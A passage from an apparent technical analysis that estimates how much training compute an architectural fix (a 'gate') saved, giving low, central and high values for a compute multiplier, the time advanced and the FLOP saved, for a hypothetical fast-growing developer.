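The low value of m starts from the 3.5-trillion-token run and applies both downward corrections, one for the option of training a larger model and one for normalization as the next-best alternative. The central value uses the same run without these corrections, because the flattening of the curve would raise m and because many developers want small models. The high value uses the 48-layer run without corrections.

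The combined value is the compute saved during T, as in the formula for an early fix. Calculating it requires an assumption about how much compute the users of the gate had. The last row assumes a company whose training compute was growing fourfold a year and had reached a rate of 10²⁶ FLOP a year in May 2025. In the central case, T is the two months after that date, when the company used about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the high case, T is the 23 months before that date, when compute budgets were much smaller and the company used 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

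| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier, m | 1.01, after both downward corrections | 1.10, from the longest run | 1.5, from the 48-layer run with its weak baseline |
| Time advanced, T | 0, if the search owed nothing to the diagnosis | 2 months, from a one in four chance of an eight-month delay | 23 months, if engineers had adopted the 2023 proposal at once |
| Search compute saved (FLOP) | 0, because the team ran the full search | 0, for the same reason | 1.2 × 10²³, if four variants had replaced 24 |
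| Training compute saved (FLOP) | 0, because T is zero | 1.7 × 10²⁴, or 9 percent of two months' use | 2.2 × 10²⁵, or a third of 23 months' use |
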